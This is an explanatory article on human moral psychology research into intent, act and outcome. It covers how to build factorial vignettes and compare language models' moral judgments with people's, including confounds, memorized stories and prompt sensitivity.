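# Do language models weigh intent, act and outcome as people do?

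## How people weigh intent, act and outcome

Psychologists use "moral judgment" to mean deciding whether someone did wrong and how much to blame them. Since at least the 1930s, when Jean Piaget studied such judgments in children, researchers have asked which facts they depend on, usually considering what the person intended, what kind of act it was, and what resulted. Language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots, now make moral judgments too, and researchers have begun to repeat the old experiments on them. Comparing models with people requires knowing how people judge, and people's judgments depend a good deal on how researchers ask for them.

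### Four dinners

Intent and outcome can combine in four ways, as when a host serves a cousin a dish with peanuts in it. In intentional harm, the host knows that peanuts make the cousin ill, serves the dish for that reason, and the cousin falls ill. In attempted harm, the host serves the dish to hurt the cousin, wrongly believing he is allergic, and nothing happens. In accidental harm, the host means well, but nobody has told the host about the cousin's allergy, and the cousin falls ill. In the last case, the host means no harm and the cousin has no allergy, so nobody is harmed.

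Intent covers what the agent aimed at, wanted or believed would happen. Outcome is what happened as a result, including anything due to luck. Act type is the kind of deed, apart from its results. It is the same in all four dinners because the host serves the same food each time. It would change if, for example, the host lied about the ingredients or kept quiet while the cousin helped himself. People care about these differences too. Cushman and Young (2011) report that ordinary people judge killing as worse than letting die. This is an example of omission bias, which means judging harm done by acting as worse than equal or greater harm allowed by not acting.

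In psychology, a vignette is a short story written for an experiment and followed by a question. An experiment that uses every combination of its factors, as the dinners do for intent and outcome, has a factorial design. This design lets the experimenter estimate each factor's weight, meaning how far the judgment moves when only that factor changes.

Young and Saxe (2011), in *When ignorance is no excuse*, ran very nearly this experiment. Each of 177 people read one of eight stories, four about a food allergy and four about sleeping with a sibling, and rated how morally wrong the decision to act was, from 1 (not at all) to 7 (very). The mean ratings were these:

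| Intent | Outcome | Allergy | Incest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | Bad (meant and done) | 6.50 | 6.40 |
| Bad | Neutral (attempted) | 6.00 | 4.20 |
| Neutral | Bad (accidental) | 3.16 | 4.40 |
| Neutral | Neutral | 2.50 | 2.86 |

In the allergy stories, changing the intent moves the rating by 3.3 points if the cousin falls ill and by 3.5 if he does not. Changing the outcome moves it by only 0.5 or 0.7 points, and neither difference was statistically significant. Intent therefore has roughly six times the weight of outcome. In the incest stories, the two have about equal weight. Changing the intent moves the rating by 2.0 or 1.3 points, and changing the outcome moves it by 1.5 or 2.2. Each story had about twenty-two people on average, so none of these means is precise, but the contrast between the two columns is large.

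### Where intent counts for less

Moral psychologists class incest and eating taboo substances as purity violations. Young and Saxe predicted that innocent intent would excuse these violations less than it excuses harm, and their first experiment, with 241 people, provides the clearest evidence. On average, participants rated the wrongness of accidental harm at 2.05, accidental incest at 4.24, and accidentally consuming dog meat or urine at 5.28. The deliberate versions all scored between 6.0 and 6.7, so people did not simply judge purity violations more harshly regardless of intent.

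Young and Saxe asked other people to rate how upsetting the stories were and how much control, knowledge and intent the agent had. The harm and incest stories got similar ratings, which suggests that readers did not find accidental incest more upsetting or doubt that anyone could commit it unknowingly. Judgments of wrongness were also not just reports of disgust, since people rated deliberate incest as more wrong than accidental incest (5.49 against 4.50) but not reliably more disgusting.

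A last experiment compared two kinds of failed attempt at incest. In one, a fire alarm interrupts an agent who is about to sleep with a sibling. In the other, the agent sleeps with someone they wrongly believe is a sibling. People rated the interrupted attempt as worse (5.65 against 4.20), though both agents intended incest and neither committed it. The corresponding failed attempts at harm scored 5.85 and 6.00. In the purity case, people seem to give weight to what nearly happened, which a simple scheme of intent and outcome leaves out.

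Researchers have disputed ever since how general the purity finding is. It holds up well when tested with the original stories. *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains* (Sweetman and Newman, 2020) repeated one of the experiments with 400 people instead of the original 80 and found a slightly larger effect, with a partial eta squared of 0.11 against 0.07. Partial eta squared is the share of variation an effect explains after setting aside the variation explained by other effects. But the replication used the same single pair of stories, one about a poisoned cousin and one about a long-lost sibling. Critics had pointed out that purity stories in this literature tend to be weirder and less severe than the harm stories, and that the agent in them often affects only himself.

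In 2020 Tom Kupfer led a study that tried to remove these differences with fourteen pairs of everyday acts, each matching a disgusting act with a harmful one, such as breaking wind in a full lift just before getting out and pressing all its buttons. Among 237 people, intent mattered about as much for disgusting acts as for harmful ones, and the remaining difference was not statistically significant. In a later review, *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) conclude that mental states play an equal role in judgments of both kinds of act once the information about intent is matched.

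That conclusion looks too strong. Sweetman and McManus (2026), in *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, re-ran the matched study with 234 people and found a small but statistically significant difference. They also reanalysed the 2020 data, which had seemed to show no effect, using a statistical model that treats the rating scale as ordered steps. The original analysis had assumed equal distances between the steps. The effect was significant in the reanalysis too. So the difference between harm and purity probably exists, but the older stories make it look larger than it is. A language model that gave intent the same weight in both domains would differ greatly from people on the 2011 stories but only slightly on the matched ones.

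### Agent, deed and consequence

In all of these experiments the deed stays fixed within each story while intent or outcome changes. The Agent-Deed-Consequence model, which Veljko Dubljević and Eric Racine proposed in 2014, includes the deed as a separate factor. It holds that people quickly reach a moral verdict by combining positive or negative evaluations of the agent's character and intentions, the deed, and the consequences. These correspond respectively to virtue ethics, which focuses on the person, deontology, which focuses on duties and forbidden acts, and consequentialism, which focuses on the balance of good and harm. When all three evaluations agree, the verdict is obvious. When one conflicts with the other two, the model predicts that people will often excuse it, for instance by forgiving a bad result if a decent person did the right thing.

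Dubljević, Sattler and Racine (2018), in *Deciphering moral intuition*, tested how people weigh intent, act and outcome with two vignettes, kept from seven they had drafted. In the low-stakes vignette, a man has stepped on a bloody needle and his doctor suspects syphilis. He has either been loyal to his wife or cheated on her, and he either tells her the truth about the suspicion or lies. Two weeks later, either it proves a false alarm, or he is ill and she has the first symptoms. In the high-stakes vignette, a jewel thief hijacks a small plane. A martial arts instructor on board wants either to protect the others or to keep the jewels for himself. He either calms the thief or cripples him with a blow to the neck, and the pilot and four passengers either survive or die.

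The question was how morally acceptable the man's conduct was, on a scale from 1 to 10. In the first experiment 525 people rated all eight versions of the syphilis story. In the second, 786 people read just one version of each story. The weights below are in points on that scale, for a change from the negative description to the positive one:

| Story and design | Agent | Deed | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
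| Syphilis, all versions per person | 1.86 | 4.44 | 0.55 |
| Syphilis, one version per person | 2.05 | 4.17 | 1.21 |
| Hijacking, one version per person | 0.50 | 1.46 | 2.93 |

The relative weight of act and outcome reverses between the two stories. In the syphilis story, lying or telling the truth matters most and the outcome hardly counts, while in the hijacking story the outcome counts twice as much as the act. Dubljević and colleagues take this as a sign that the weights depend on context and that no component is inherently strongest. That seems right, but two stories are not enough to show that the stakes cause the reversal. The stories also differ in setting, in the act itself (a lie or a crippling blow), and in how far apart the good and bad versions are. Five deaths differ more from a happy ending than a curable disease does. Each weight therefore applies only to the particular contrast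 written into the story.

The agent component also means different things in the two stories. In the hijacking, it is the motive for the act, which is intent in the ordinary sense. In the syphilis story, it is the man's record of fidelity, which is not direct evidence of what he wants when he talks to his wife. The agent column therefore can't be read as the weight of intent in both stories.

The components also affect one another. In the second experiment, a history of loyalty improved people's judgment of the husband much more if he also told the truth. If he lied and the couple fell ill, loyalty made almost no difference. In interviews before the main study, several people explained that a loyal man who lies to his wife might only have lacked the chance to cheat. They were using the deed to revise their opinion of the agent, so adding up three separate evaluations cannot fully explain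 their judgments.

*Morality on the road* (2025) tested the model on everyday driving. Its participants were 274 people with at least a master's degree in philosophy, mostly in North America. In one story, a caring or abusive parent, late for school with a child in the car, meets a yellow light and either stops or speeds up. The child then either gets to school on time or misses school after a minor accident. All three components affected how acceptable participants found the parent's behavior, and consequence had the smallest effect, as in the syphilis story. Agent accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in ratings, deed for 12 percent and consequence for 4 percent. A caring parent who stopped averaged 7.8 out of 10, and an abusive parent who sped up averaged 2.9. A caring parent who sped up and an abusive parent who stopped both averaged about 4.6.

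The versions of a second story, about driving a cat to the animal hospital, explained little of the variation in the ratings, and did not do so reliably. The percentages above come from a re-analysis without that story, so the test supports the model on only one story, for an unusual group of judges. The researchers had expected philosophers who leaned towards utilitarianism to give more weight to consequences, and those who leaned towards deontology to give more weight to the deed, but they found no such differences.

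### Wrongness and blame

The experiments with the husband, the hijacker and the late parent all asked whether conduct was acceptable. A question about blame might have given consequences a different weight, and the best evidence for this is older. *Crime and punishment* (Cushman, 2008) begins with two men, Hal and Peter, who drink at the same bar and drive home drunk on icy roads. Both lose control. Hal hits a tree, and Peter hits and kills a young girl playing in the snow. In Massachusetts, when Cushman wrote, Hal could expect a $250 fine and Peter at least two and a half years in prison. They seem to have behaved equally badly, yet few people would give them the same sentence. People judge the same conduct more harshly when it happens to end badly. Psychologists call this the outcome effect, and philosophers discuss it as moral luck.

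Cushman suspected that judgments of wrongness are about the act, while judgments of blame are about how much the person is at fault. To test this, he split intent into belief and desire, and varied belief, desire and outcome independently. He made the split partly because people do not apply the word "intentional" neutrally. They tend to call a foreseen side effect intentional if it is bad and unintentional if it is good, which is known as the Knobe effect.

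In one of his vignettes Jenny is welding in a sculpture class while her partner holds the metal. She wants to burn her partner's hand or does not; she thinks the heat will reach it or does not; the partner gets burned, or happens to let go in time. Cushman wrote all eight combinations for each of eight settings, 64 vignettes in total. Every participant read eight of them, one per setting and one per combination, and answered a single type of question throughout, with 160 people for each type. The table gives the percentage of the variation within a setting that each factor explained:

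| Question | Belief | Desire | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| How wrong was the behavior? | 62 | 21 | 3 |
| Was it permissible or forbidden? | 63 | 21 | 3 |
| How much blame does the agent deserve? | 50 | 13 | 22 |
| How much should the agent be punished? | 38 | 30 | 20 |

The figures in the table are shares of variation, so they cannot be compared directly with the point differences from the other experiments. Judgments of wrongness and permissibility depend almost entirely on the agent's state of mind. Blame and punishment depend on it too, but harm accounts for about seven times as much of the variation in them as it does in wrongness.

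Belief mattered more than desire for every question, which Cushman finds intuitive. In his example, serving a guest a cake one believes is poisoned is wrong even without any wish to hurt him, but merely hoping that a cake is poisoned, without believing it is, does not make serving it wrong. The factors' effects also mostly added up rather than depending on one another. Agents who caused harm purely by accident received some blame, and those who tried to cause harm and failed received a lot.

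The difference between wrongness and blame grew in a third experiment, where Cushman changed the "no harm" cases. The partner now got burned in those cases too, but by picking up another piece of hot metal rather than by Jenny's welding. Wrongness ratings depended on belief, desire and outcome much as before. For blame, whether the agent had caused the injury now explained 56 percent of the variation, and belief only 25 percent. People blamed a would-be attacker less when the victim was injured in some other way than when the victim was unharmed.

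Cushman tested this odd result with a separate story. A runner sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly convinced that the rival has a deadly allergy to them. The rival is unharmed in one version and dies in the other, from an allergy to hazelnuts that were already in the salad. The share of people who said the runner should spend no time in prison was 19.5 percent when the rival lived and 34.5 percent when he died. In a second sample, the shares were 16 and 45 percent. Cushman calls this "blame blocking" and proposes that some people stop considering what the agent meant to do once a harm has occurred that he did not cause. In his view, people assign blame by looking for the cause of a harm as well as by judging the agent's state of mind. Other psychologists attribute much of the effect of outcomes on blame to people inferring that the agent was careless. Cushman acknowledges that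 the prison result comes from one pair of stories, but the reduction in blame in the third experiment held across eight settings.

Cushman also points out that his own field had mixed up these questions. Researchers who followed Piaget asked whether someone had acted badly, wrongly or naughtily, and concluded that adults judge by intent. Researchers in attribution theory asked about blame, responsibility and punishment, and concluded that adults first require that the agent caused harm. Cushman's evidence suggests that these conclusions, which for decades looked like rival theories of the same thing, were in good part answers to different questions.

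The same mistake is easy to make with a language model. Suppose a model gives nearly the same rating to Jenny's successful attempt to burn her partner and to her failed one. People do about the same when asked how wrong she was, but they give the outcome more weight when asked how much punishment she deserves. If a researcher compares the model's ratings of wrongness with published human ratings of blame, the comparison will show a gap that would also appear between two groups of people asked those two questions. Researchers therefore have to ask the model and people the same question, in the same words, before they claim that the model does or does not match people.

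Asking whether an act is "wrong" or "acceptable" does not guarantee that people will give outcomes little weight. In the hijacking story, the question was about acceptability and the consequence still mattered most. According to Kupfer and colleagues, judgments of character depend heavily on motives. People often still give praise when a good result was beyond the person's control, but they cut blame sharply when a bad one was. Children's judgments also depend on the question. By four or five they begin to treat accidents as less naughty, but their views on punishment stay tied to the outcome until about seven.

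The weight people give to intent also differs between communities. Most of the figures above come from volunteers who answered online in English. Kupfer and colleagues cite a comparison of ten communities in which participants from Los Angeles and rural Ukraine paid more attention to mental states than participants from eight small-scale societies did. In all ten, the weight given to intent varied with the case.

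## Writing scenarios that vary one factor at a time

To estimate how much weight a model gives to intent, act or outcome, researchers need stories in which only one of them changes. They usually choose the factors, write a template with a gap for each, fill the gaps in every combination, ask people to check that each change altered only the intended factor, and finalize the wording before any model judges the stories. Most mistakes happen in the template, and they are hard to notice later because the results look clean even when a story is badly written.

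### One story in eight versions

Three factors with two levels each give eight versions, as in the Agent-Deed-Consequence stories, and each further two-level factor doubles the number. The levels need as much thought as the factors, as the syphilis and hijacking stories show. More than two levels can help if the factor is a quantity. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) used a scenario where an AI agent must decide whether to act on a chemical leak, with five levels of harm ranging from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. With five levels, a researcher can see whether a response moves steadily in one direction as the harm grows.

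This template varies intent, act type and outcome. Every version opens the same way: "Omar is about to present an offer to a client. His colleague Nina has checked his slides and noticed that one price is wrong." Three sentences follow, one for each factor.

| Intent | Act type | Outcome | Text after the opening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Lie | Good | She wants him to stay calm and win the contract. She tells him that all the prices are correct. The client misses the mistake, and Omar wins the contract. |
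| Good | Lie | Bad | She wants him to stay calm and win the contract. She tells him that all the prices are correct. The client spots the mistake, and Omar loses the contract. |
| Good | Silence | Good | She wants him to stay calm and win the contract. She does not tell him about the wrong price. The client misses the mistake, and Omar wins the contract. |
| Good | Silence | Bad | She wants him to stay calm and win the contract. She does not tell him about the wrong price. The client spots the mistake, and Omar loses the contract. |
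| Bad | Lie | Good | She wants him to slip up and lose the contract. She tells him that all the prices are correct. The client misses the mistake, and Omar wins the contract. |
| Bad | Lie | Bad | She wants him to slip up and lose the contract. She tells him that all the prices are correct. The client spots the mistake, and Omar loses the contract. |
| Bad | Silence | Good | She wants him to slip up and lose the contract. She does not tell him about the wrong price. The client misses the mistake, and Omar wins the contract. |
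| Bad | Silence | Bad | She wants him to slip up and lose the contract. She does not tell him about the wrong price. The client spots the mistake, and Omar loses the contract. |

The same question follows each version, such as "How wrong was Nina's behavior?" The weight of the outcome is the average difference in ratings within the four pairs of versions that differ only in their last sentence. If the four differences are unequal, the factors interact. For example, a lost contract might count against Nina only if she lied.

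All eight combinations have to make sense, which rules out many plots. A poisoning, for example, is hard to write with a well-meaning poisoner. Nina's story works because a kind colleague and a spiteful one could both hide the mistake, and because the ending depends on the client's attention, which she doesn't control. However, the intent sentence changes both her desire and her belief, which Cushman kept separate. If Nina wants Omar to stay calm, she presumably also believes that the truth would rattle him. To test belief and desire separately, the writer would need a fourth gap and sixteen versions.

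### How one word changes two factors

Suppose the writer makes the bad ending livelier: "The client spots the glaring mistake, and Omar loses the contract." In the good ending, the client still "misses the mistake." "Glaring" implies that the error was easy to see, so readers of the bad ending will infer that Nina expected the client to see it. The two endings now differ in both the outcome and what Nina seems to have believed when she spoke. If readers of the bad ending rate her a point more harshly, nobody can tell how much of that point is due to the outcome. The word has to go into all eight versions or none. "She tricks him into thinking that the prices are correct" would cause similar trouble in the lie versions, because "tricks" suggests malice.

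Removing loaded words does not fully solve the problem, because readers also fill in what a story leaves out. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, point out that people who learn one fact about a scenario revise their beliefs about other facts. If a survey calls a country a democracy, for example, respondents also change their minds about where it is. Likewise, someone who reads that the client spotted Nina's mistake may conclude that it was easy to spot, even without the word "glaring," and so that Nina was careless. Some psychologists think this inference explains much of the effect of outcomes on blame. The writer can limit the inference by adding a sentence to the scenario's opening, such as "About half of all clients would notice a mistake like this."

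Models, like people, fill in details that a scenario leaves out. In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) used language models to simulate demand for products and compared the results with a real experiment on 40 of them. When the experimental treatment in the prompt changed, the models also filled in unstated circumstances differently, sometimes with implausible results. Stating those circumstances can help, but it makes them unnaturally prominent. Gui and Toubia recommend telling the model how the experiment is designed, which improved results for every model they tested. This suits demand forecasts better than comparisons of moral judgments, because it gives the model information that the human participants did not have. For moral judgments, it is fairer to state the circumstances in a background sentence that both people and models read, even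 if that draws some attention to them.

Contrasts between acting and failing to act are especially easy to get wrong, because the natural way to write them also changes who does the deed or what the outcome is. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with mirrored pairs of scenarios. In one pair, a friend can put down a badly injured deer. In the action version, he is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether to tell him to do it. In the omission version, he will do it unless someone stops him, and the question is whether to stop him. The deer either dies quickly or keeps suffering in both versions, but doing nothing leads to suffering in the action version and to a quick death in the omission version. Someone who wants the deer put down answers "yes" and then "no," while someone who prefers not to act, whatever happens to the deer, answers "no" both times.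 The same design would work for judging a finished act, with an agent who either tells the friend to go ahead or doesn't stop him.

### Checking the versions and freezing them

The writer can't tell by rereading whether a change altered only one factor, because the writer already knows what each sentence is for. Other people have to read the versions and answer questions about the facts rather than about right and wrong. For Nina's story, they might say what she wanted, whether she said anything untrue, how things turned out for Omar, and how likely it was beforehand that the client would notice. Each change should affect only the answer about the factor that was changed. If readers of the bad ending think the client was more likely to notice than other readers do, the story needs rewriting. Different people should later judge Nina, or the factual questions will influence their moral judgments.

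Automatic checks take less work but catch less. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) rewrote moral dilemmas and compared them with the originals using sentence embeddings, which represent meaning as lists of numbers. The average similarity was 0.90, against 0.27 for random pairs. This is good evidence that the rewritten dilemmas kept their subject, but adding a word like "glaring" would probably barely change the score. *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs* (2026) combines a count of moral words with human review. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the vignettes, and those with too little moral language were rejected using a dictionary of more than 3,000 words with moral scores. Two experts then checked whether distracting details added to the stories were morally irrelevant, and after 30 vignettes they agreed almost completely that the details were irrelevant.

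Using only one wording of each version is also risky. Libert and colleagues wrote every scenario in five paraphrases with the same facts and figures. At a single level of harm or stakes, changing only the paraphrase shifted how often a model took the measured action by as much as 99 percentage points. An effect measured with one wording may therefore come from the wording rather than the factor being varied. Researchers usually guard against this by using several paraphrases and, as Cushman did, several unrelated settings.

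Freezing means fixing the texts, the questions and the rules for leaving out answers before the main data come in. Otherwise researchers may be tempted to drop stories that "didn't work," and the choice of stories can change the results a great deal. Lee and colleagues had 657 usable mirrored pairs and kept 218 on which a model gave conflicting answers when playing five kinds of moral philosopher. On the selected pairs, the eight models they tested chose inaction in both versions about 30 percent of the time on average, compared with about 17 percent on a random sample of all the pairs. Lee and colleagues selected difficult cases on purpose and reported the comparison, but a researcher who dropped unpromising stories after seeing the answers could produce a gap of the same size without noticing.

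### OffTheRails: a worked example

*Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) introduces OffTheRails, a set of 400 moral dilemmas built with this procedure. The set contains eight versions of each of 50 scenarios. The researchers chose three factors that they could draw as causal diagrams. In every story, an agent's project does some good and some harm.

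The harm is either a means to the good, so that the good can't happen without it, or a side effect, and this difference bears on intent. Either the harm is avoidable or it would happen anyway from another cause, which determines whether the agent's choice makes any difference to the outcome. Finally, the agent either brings the harm about or fails to prevent it, which is a difference in the type of act.

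GPT-4 filled in the template. In one scenario, Noor, an architect, can renovate a city park, but she has to close a recreational space that residents love as a means to improving it. The closure would not happen without her in the avoidable version, while in the unavoidable version a city construction mandate would cause it anyway. In the omission version, a colleague is about to renovate the park and Noor does not prevent it. GPT-4 could not reliably distinguish means from side effects when it wrote both at once, so Fränken and colleagues requested each structure separately and then had the model add the remaining variations. A program combined the parts into finished stories.

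Having a model write its own test could favor that model. In a poster for the project, *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models* (2024), Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues note that a model can fill in a template without being good at the test itself. This reduces the problem, but GPT-4 still chose every setting and harm, and then judged them.

In an earlier version of the dilemmas, changing the harm from a means to a side effect also changed how bad it was. *Off The Rails*, a 2023 workshop paper by Fränken, Khawaja and colleagues, reports that two of its authors inspected all 50 completed templates and judged that about 90 percent followed the intended structure. But when five members of the lab rated the ten scenarios used with human participants, the harm averaged 4.10 out of 5 in the means stories and only 2.80 in the side-effect stories. The good averaged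 4.40 and 3.10. In one means story, an officer ordered the killing of a child, while in one side-effect story, longer school days tired out a kindergarten class. When 100 people judged these stories, none of the three factors reliably affected how permissible they found the agent's conduct, but the severity of the harm affected it strongly.

For the 2024 version, GPT-4 therefore wrote each harm and each benefit at two strengths. 80 people rated the harms and benefits of ten scenarios from 1 to 7 for how good or bad they were, seeing each as a single event without the agent's decision. Ratings of mild and severe harms differed by 1.42 points, and ratings of mild and strong benefits by 0.69, as intended. Ratings no longer differed credibly between means stories and side-effect stories. Fränken and colleagues then kept only the stories in which both harm and benefit were mild, because severe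 harm can mask the effects of all other factors. Their results therefore don't cover killings and other grave cases, which make up much of the older literature.

In the main experiment, 100 people each read 16 stories, two for each combination, so that every one of the 80 stories received 20 ratings. They rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that the agent's conduct was morally permissible and that the agent intended the bad result. The table gives the differences in points, with 95 percent credible intervals in parentheses:

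| Comparison | Permissible | Intended |
|---|---|---|
| Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Avoidable minus unavoidable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
| Acting minus omitting | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

As Fränken and colleagues had predicted, people found harm less permissible if it was a means or if it was avoidable, though the differences were small for a five-point scale. Avoidability also affected judgments of intent more than the contrast between means and side effect did, even though a city mandate is not a fact about what Noor wants. Some of avoidability's effect on permissibility may therefore come from readers' inferences about her intent. Even in a carefully built template, changing one factor can also change how readers judge another.

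The paper's figures for acting and omitting do not match its text. Fränken and colleagues write that this factor had no credible effect, but the interval for permissibility lies entirely above zero, which is their own criterion for a credible effect. In these stories, people found acting *more* permissible than omitting by less than a tenth of a point, the opposite of omission bias. The text most likely means that the predicted effect did not appear.

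It isn't strong evidence against omission bias in general either, because the template changes more than whether Noor acts. She either renovates the park herself or doesn't interfere when her colleague does it, so the two versions also differ in who does the deed and how many people are involved. Fränken and colleagues suggest that the second agent may explain the weak result, and that readers may assume someone else would have renovated the park if Noor had not. In the mirrored deer story, by contrast, the friend does the deed in both versions.

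GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both from 2023, rated the same 80 stories, with 20 answers sampled per story from GPT-4 and five from Claude. Both models rated harm as less permissible and more intended when it was a means to an end or avoidable, and neither showed a clear difference between acting and omitting. All three results matched people's in direction, if the omission result is counted as no clear effect. The match on individual stories was looser, with correlations between 0.44 and 0.58. When asked about intent, the models often gave a noncommittal, neutral answer or chose the lowest rating. Both models are now old, so the study's design is more useful today than its findings.

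### Stories the model already knows

OffTheRails used new stories. Researchers who reuse published vignettes already have human data for comparison, but a model may have been trained on the vignettes, the results and decades of discussion about them. It can then give the usual human answer without weighing anything in the text. This matters most when a researcher changes only a few words of a famous story. If the model answers as it would have answered the original, the changed factor appears to have no weight.

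Riddles show the problem clearly because they have correct answers. In one, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) changed a few words in each of 30 riddles to remove the trick. In the altered version of this one, the cowboy leaves on Monday. Nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, answered 84.9 percent of the real riddles correctly but only 50.7 percent of the altered ones, because they kept giving the trick answer. The 100 people tested showed the reverse pattern, answering 50.5 percent of the real riddles and 80.5 percent of the altered ones correctly.

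Memorization seems to be a large part of the reason. When given the first 40 percent of each riddle, models could complete up to 43 percent of them almost word for word. The better a model had memorized a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and the less likely it was to solve the altered version. However, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved most of the altered riddles. All the models answered without extended reasoning, so the gap may be smaller when they reason first.

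In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) ran a similar test with moral judgments. Earlier researchers had found a correlation of 0.95 between GPT-3.5's ratings and people's on 464 published scenarios. Schröder and colleagues took 30 of these and made small wording changes that greatly altered the meaning. A person who cuts off a village elder's beard "to shame him" now does it "to shave him." A campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners becomes one to release rightfully convicted prisoners. In the study, 374 people rated either the original or the reworded items from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). The researchers also gave both sets to four models, including Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

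| Judge | Correlation with people, original items | Correlation with people, reworded items | Average change in rating after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

On the original items, the models look almost interchangeable with people. When the items were reworded, people's ratings moved about five times as far as GPT-4o-mini's. People's average rating for the beard item rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's went from −3.90 to −3.82. For the prisoners item, people's average fell from 2.60 to −1.35, while GPT-4o-mini's stayed at about 3.8. A researcher who tested only the original items would have concluded that GPT-4o-mini judges as people do.

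The experiment does not show that memory caused the failure. Some reworded items are so odd that a model might process them as typing errors, such as closing the elevator door on "an elderly mosquito," although the instructions to both people and models said that strange wording was deliberate. People may have missed some changes too. They gave a positive average rating, 1.76, to helping a man in a wheelchair "into" a busy intersection. The models might also handle small changes poorly in any story, familiar or not. A researcher could separate these explanations by making equally small changes to unpublished stories. If a model's answers reflect the changes there but not in the published stories, familiarity is the likelier cause. All four models are also old or small by the standards of late 2026, so their results should not be taken as those of current systems.

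The simplest precaution is to write new stories. *Discerning What Matters* (2025) drew on an unpublished collection of realistic vignettes, removed morally loaded language, and had an independent moral philosopher pick the best twelve. Changing the names and setting of a famous story is less safe. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models solved classic probability puzzles almost perfectly but did over 20 percent worse on average when the same puzzles were disguised. Some of the stronger models recognized the original anyway. In the Monty Hall puzzle, a game-show contestant should switch doors. When the researchers altered the puzzle so that switching was wrong, several models still recommended it.

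Researchers can also test for memorized wording if they have unpublished texts to compare with. *Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of how models handle places, asked models to pick the original wording of a description from among altered copies, where guessing would succeed 25 percent of the time. GPT-6 Luna picked the original 26.1 percent of the time for published descriptions and 26.0 percent for unpublished ones. Another model, Jev-1.14, scored 28.6 and 30.6 percent. Because both models did about as well or better on unpublished text, they apparently just preferred wording that reads naturally. It is therefore worth keeping some stories unpublished when the rest of a set comes out, so that later researchers can make the same comparison. The test only covers wording, so a model that shows no sign of memorization may still know the plot.

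## Collecting the answers and comparing the weights

After finalizing the stories, a researcher has to decide how to ask about them. With people, this mainly means choosing a scale and how many stories each person reads. With models, the researcher has more to decide, because one model can answer the same question thousands of times and small details of the prompt can change its answer. Many researchers then correlate the model's ratings with people's, but the correlation can be high even if the model weighs intent, act and outcome quite differently.

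### Asking the question

A model can rate Nina's behavior from 1 to 7 or choose between "wrong" and "not wrong." Ratings show how far a factor moves the judgment. A forced choice shows only whether the factor moves it across the line between the two answers, so a factor's weight may not show up if the model is far from that line, as models often are. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* had models choose between following and breaking a rule in moral dilemmas. For models with more than 100 billion parameters, the probability of breaking the rule was between 40 and 60 percent in only about 6.5 percent of the dilemmas.

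A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers who can see these probabilities can tell how close a forced choice between "A" and "B" was. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, add up the probabilities of all the ways to write each letter, then divide the probability of the rule-following option by the total for both options. If a model returns only text, researchers have to ask the same question many times and average the answers.

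Those answers vary partly because of the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks a token other than the most likely one. Fränken and colleagues used a temperature of 1.0 for OffTheRails, while other studies of moral judgment have used 0.6 or 0.4. Because researchers choose the temperature, they partly determine how spread out a model's answers are, which causes problems for some standard statistics.

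Each story should normally get a new conversation. If a model judges all eight versions of Nina's story in one conversation, its earlier ratings are part of the text it responds to, and it may adjust later ratings to fit them. The number of stories also affects people's ratings. In the syphilis experiment, the consequence had about twice the weight when people read one version instead of all eight. If the human participants each judged several stories, the fairest comparison is to give the model the same stories in the same order, in one conversation.

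Researchers also need a rule for refusals and unclear answers. They commonly leave these out, but a model may refuse more often when the harm is grave or the intent is malicious, and the remaining answers would then cover fewer of those stories. Reporting refusals separately for each of the eight versions lets readers see whether this happened.

### Changes that should not matter

In the Moral Machine experiment, people decide whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. Takemoto gave similar dilemmas to language models and reported preferences much like people's, such as saving humans over pets. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, repeated the experiment with 50,000 dilemmas and Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023. They got almost the same results until they changed the option labels from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)."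 With the new labels, the model chose (B) nearly every time it gave a valid answer, and almost all of its apparent preferences reversed.

The dilemmas were partly the cause, because Takemoto's program had not balanced the options between the two labels. One label always went with swerving and the other with staying on course. The program also put pets under one label and humans under the other about three times as often as the reverse. A model that always picked the same label therefore seemed to have moral preferences.

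Oh and Demberg balanced the options and tested more models. Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, was the most consistent of the four models they tested on every rewording. It changed 19.8 percent of its choices when the labels became letters and 11.3 percent when "Respond with one word only" became a question. It gave the same answer across all sixteen versions of the prompt for only 12.6 percent of the dilemmas. Mistral 7B changed 78 percent of its choices when the two scenarios swapped places, but only 10 percent when just their labels did. It was more likely choosing by position than by label. Oh and Demberg attribute the result to a preference for one label, but such a preference would have changed its choices in both cases.

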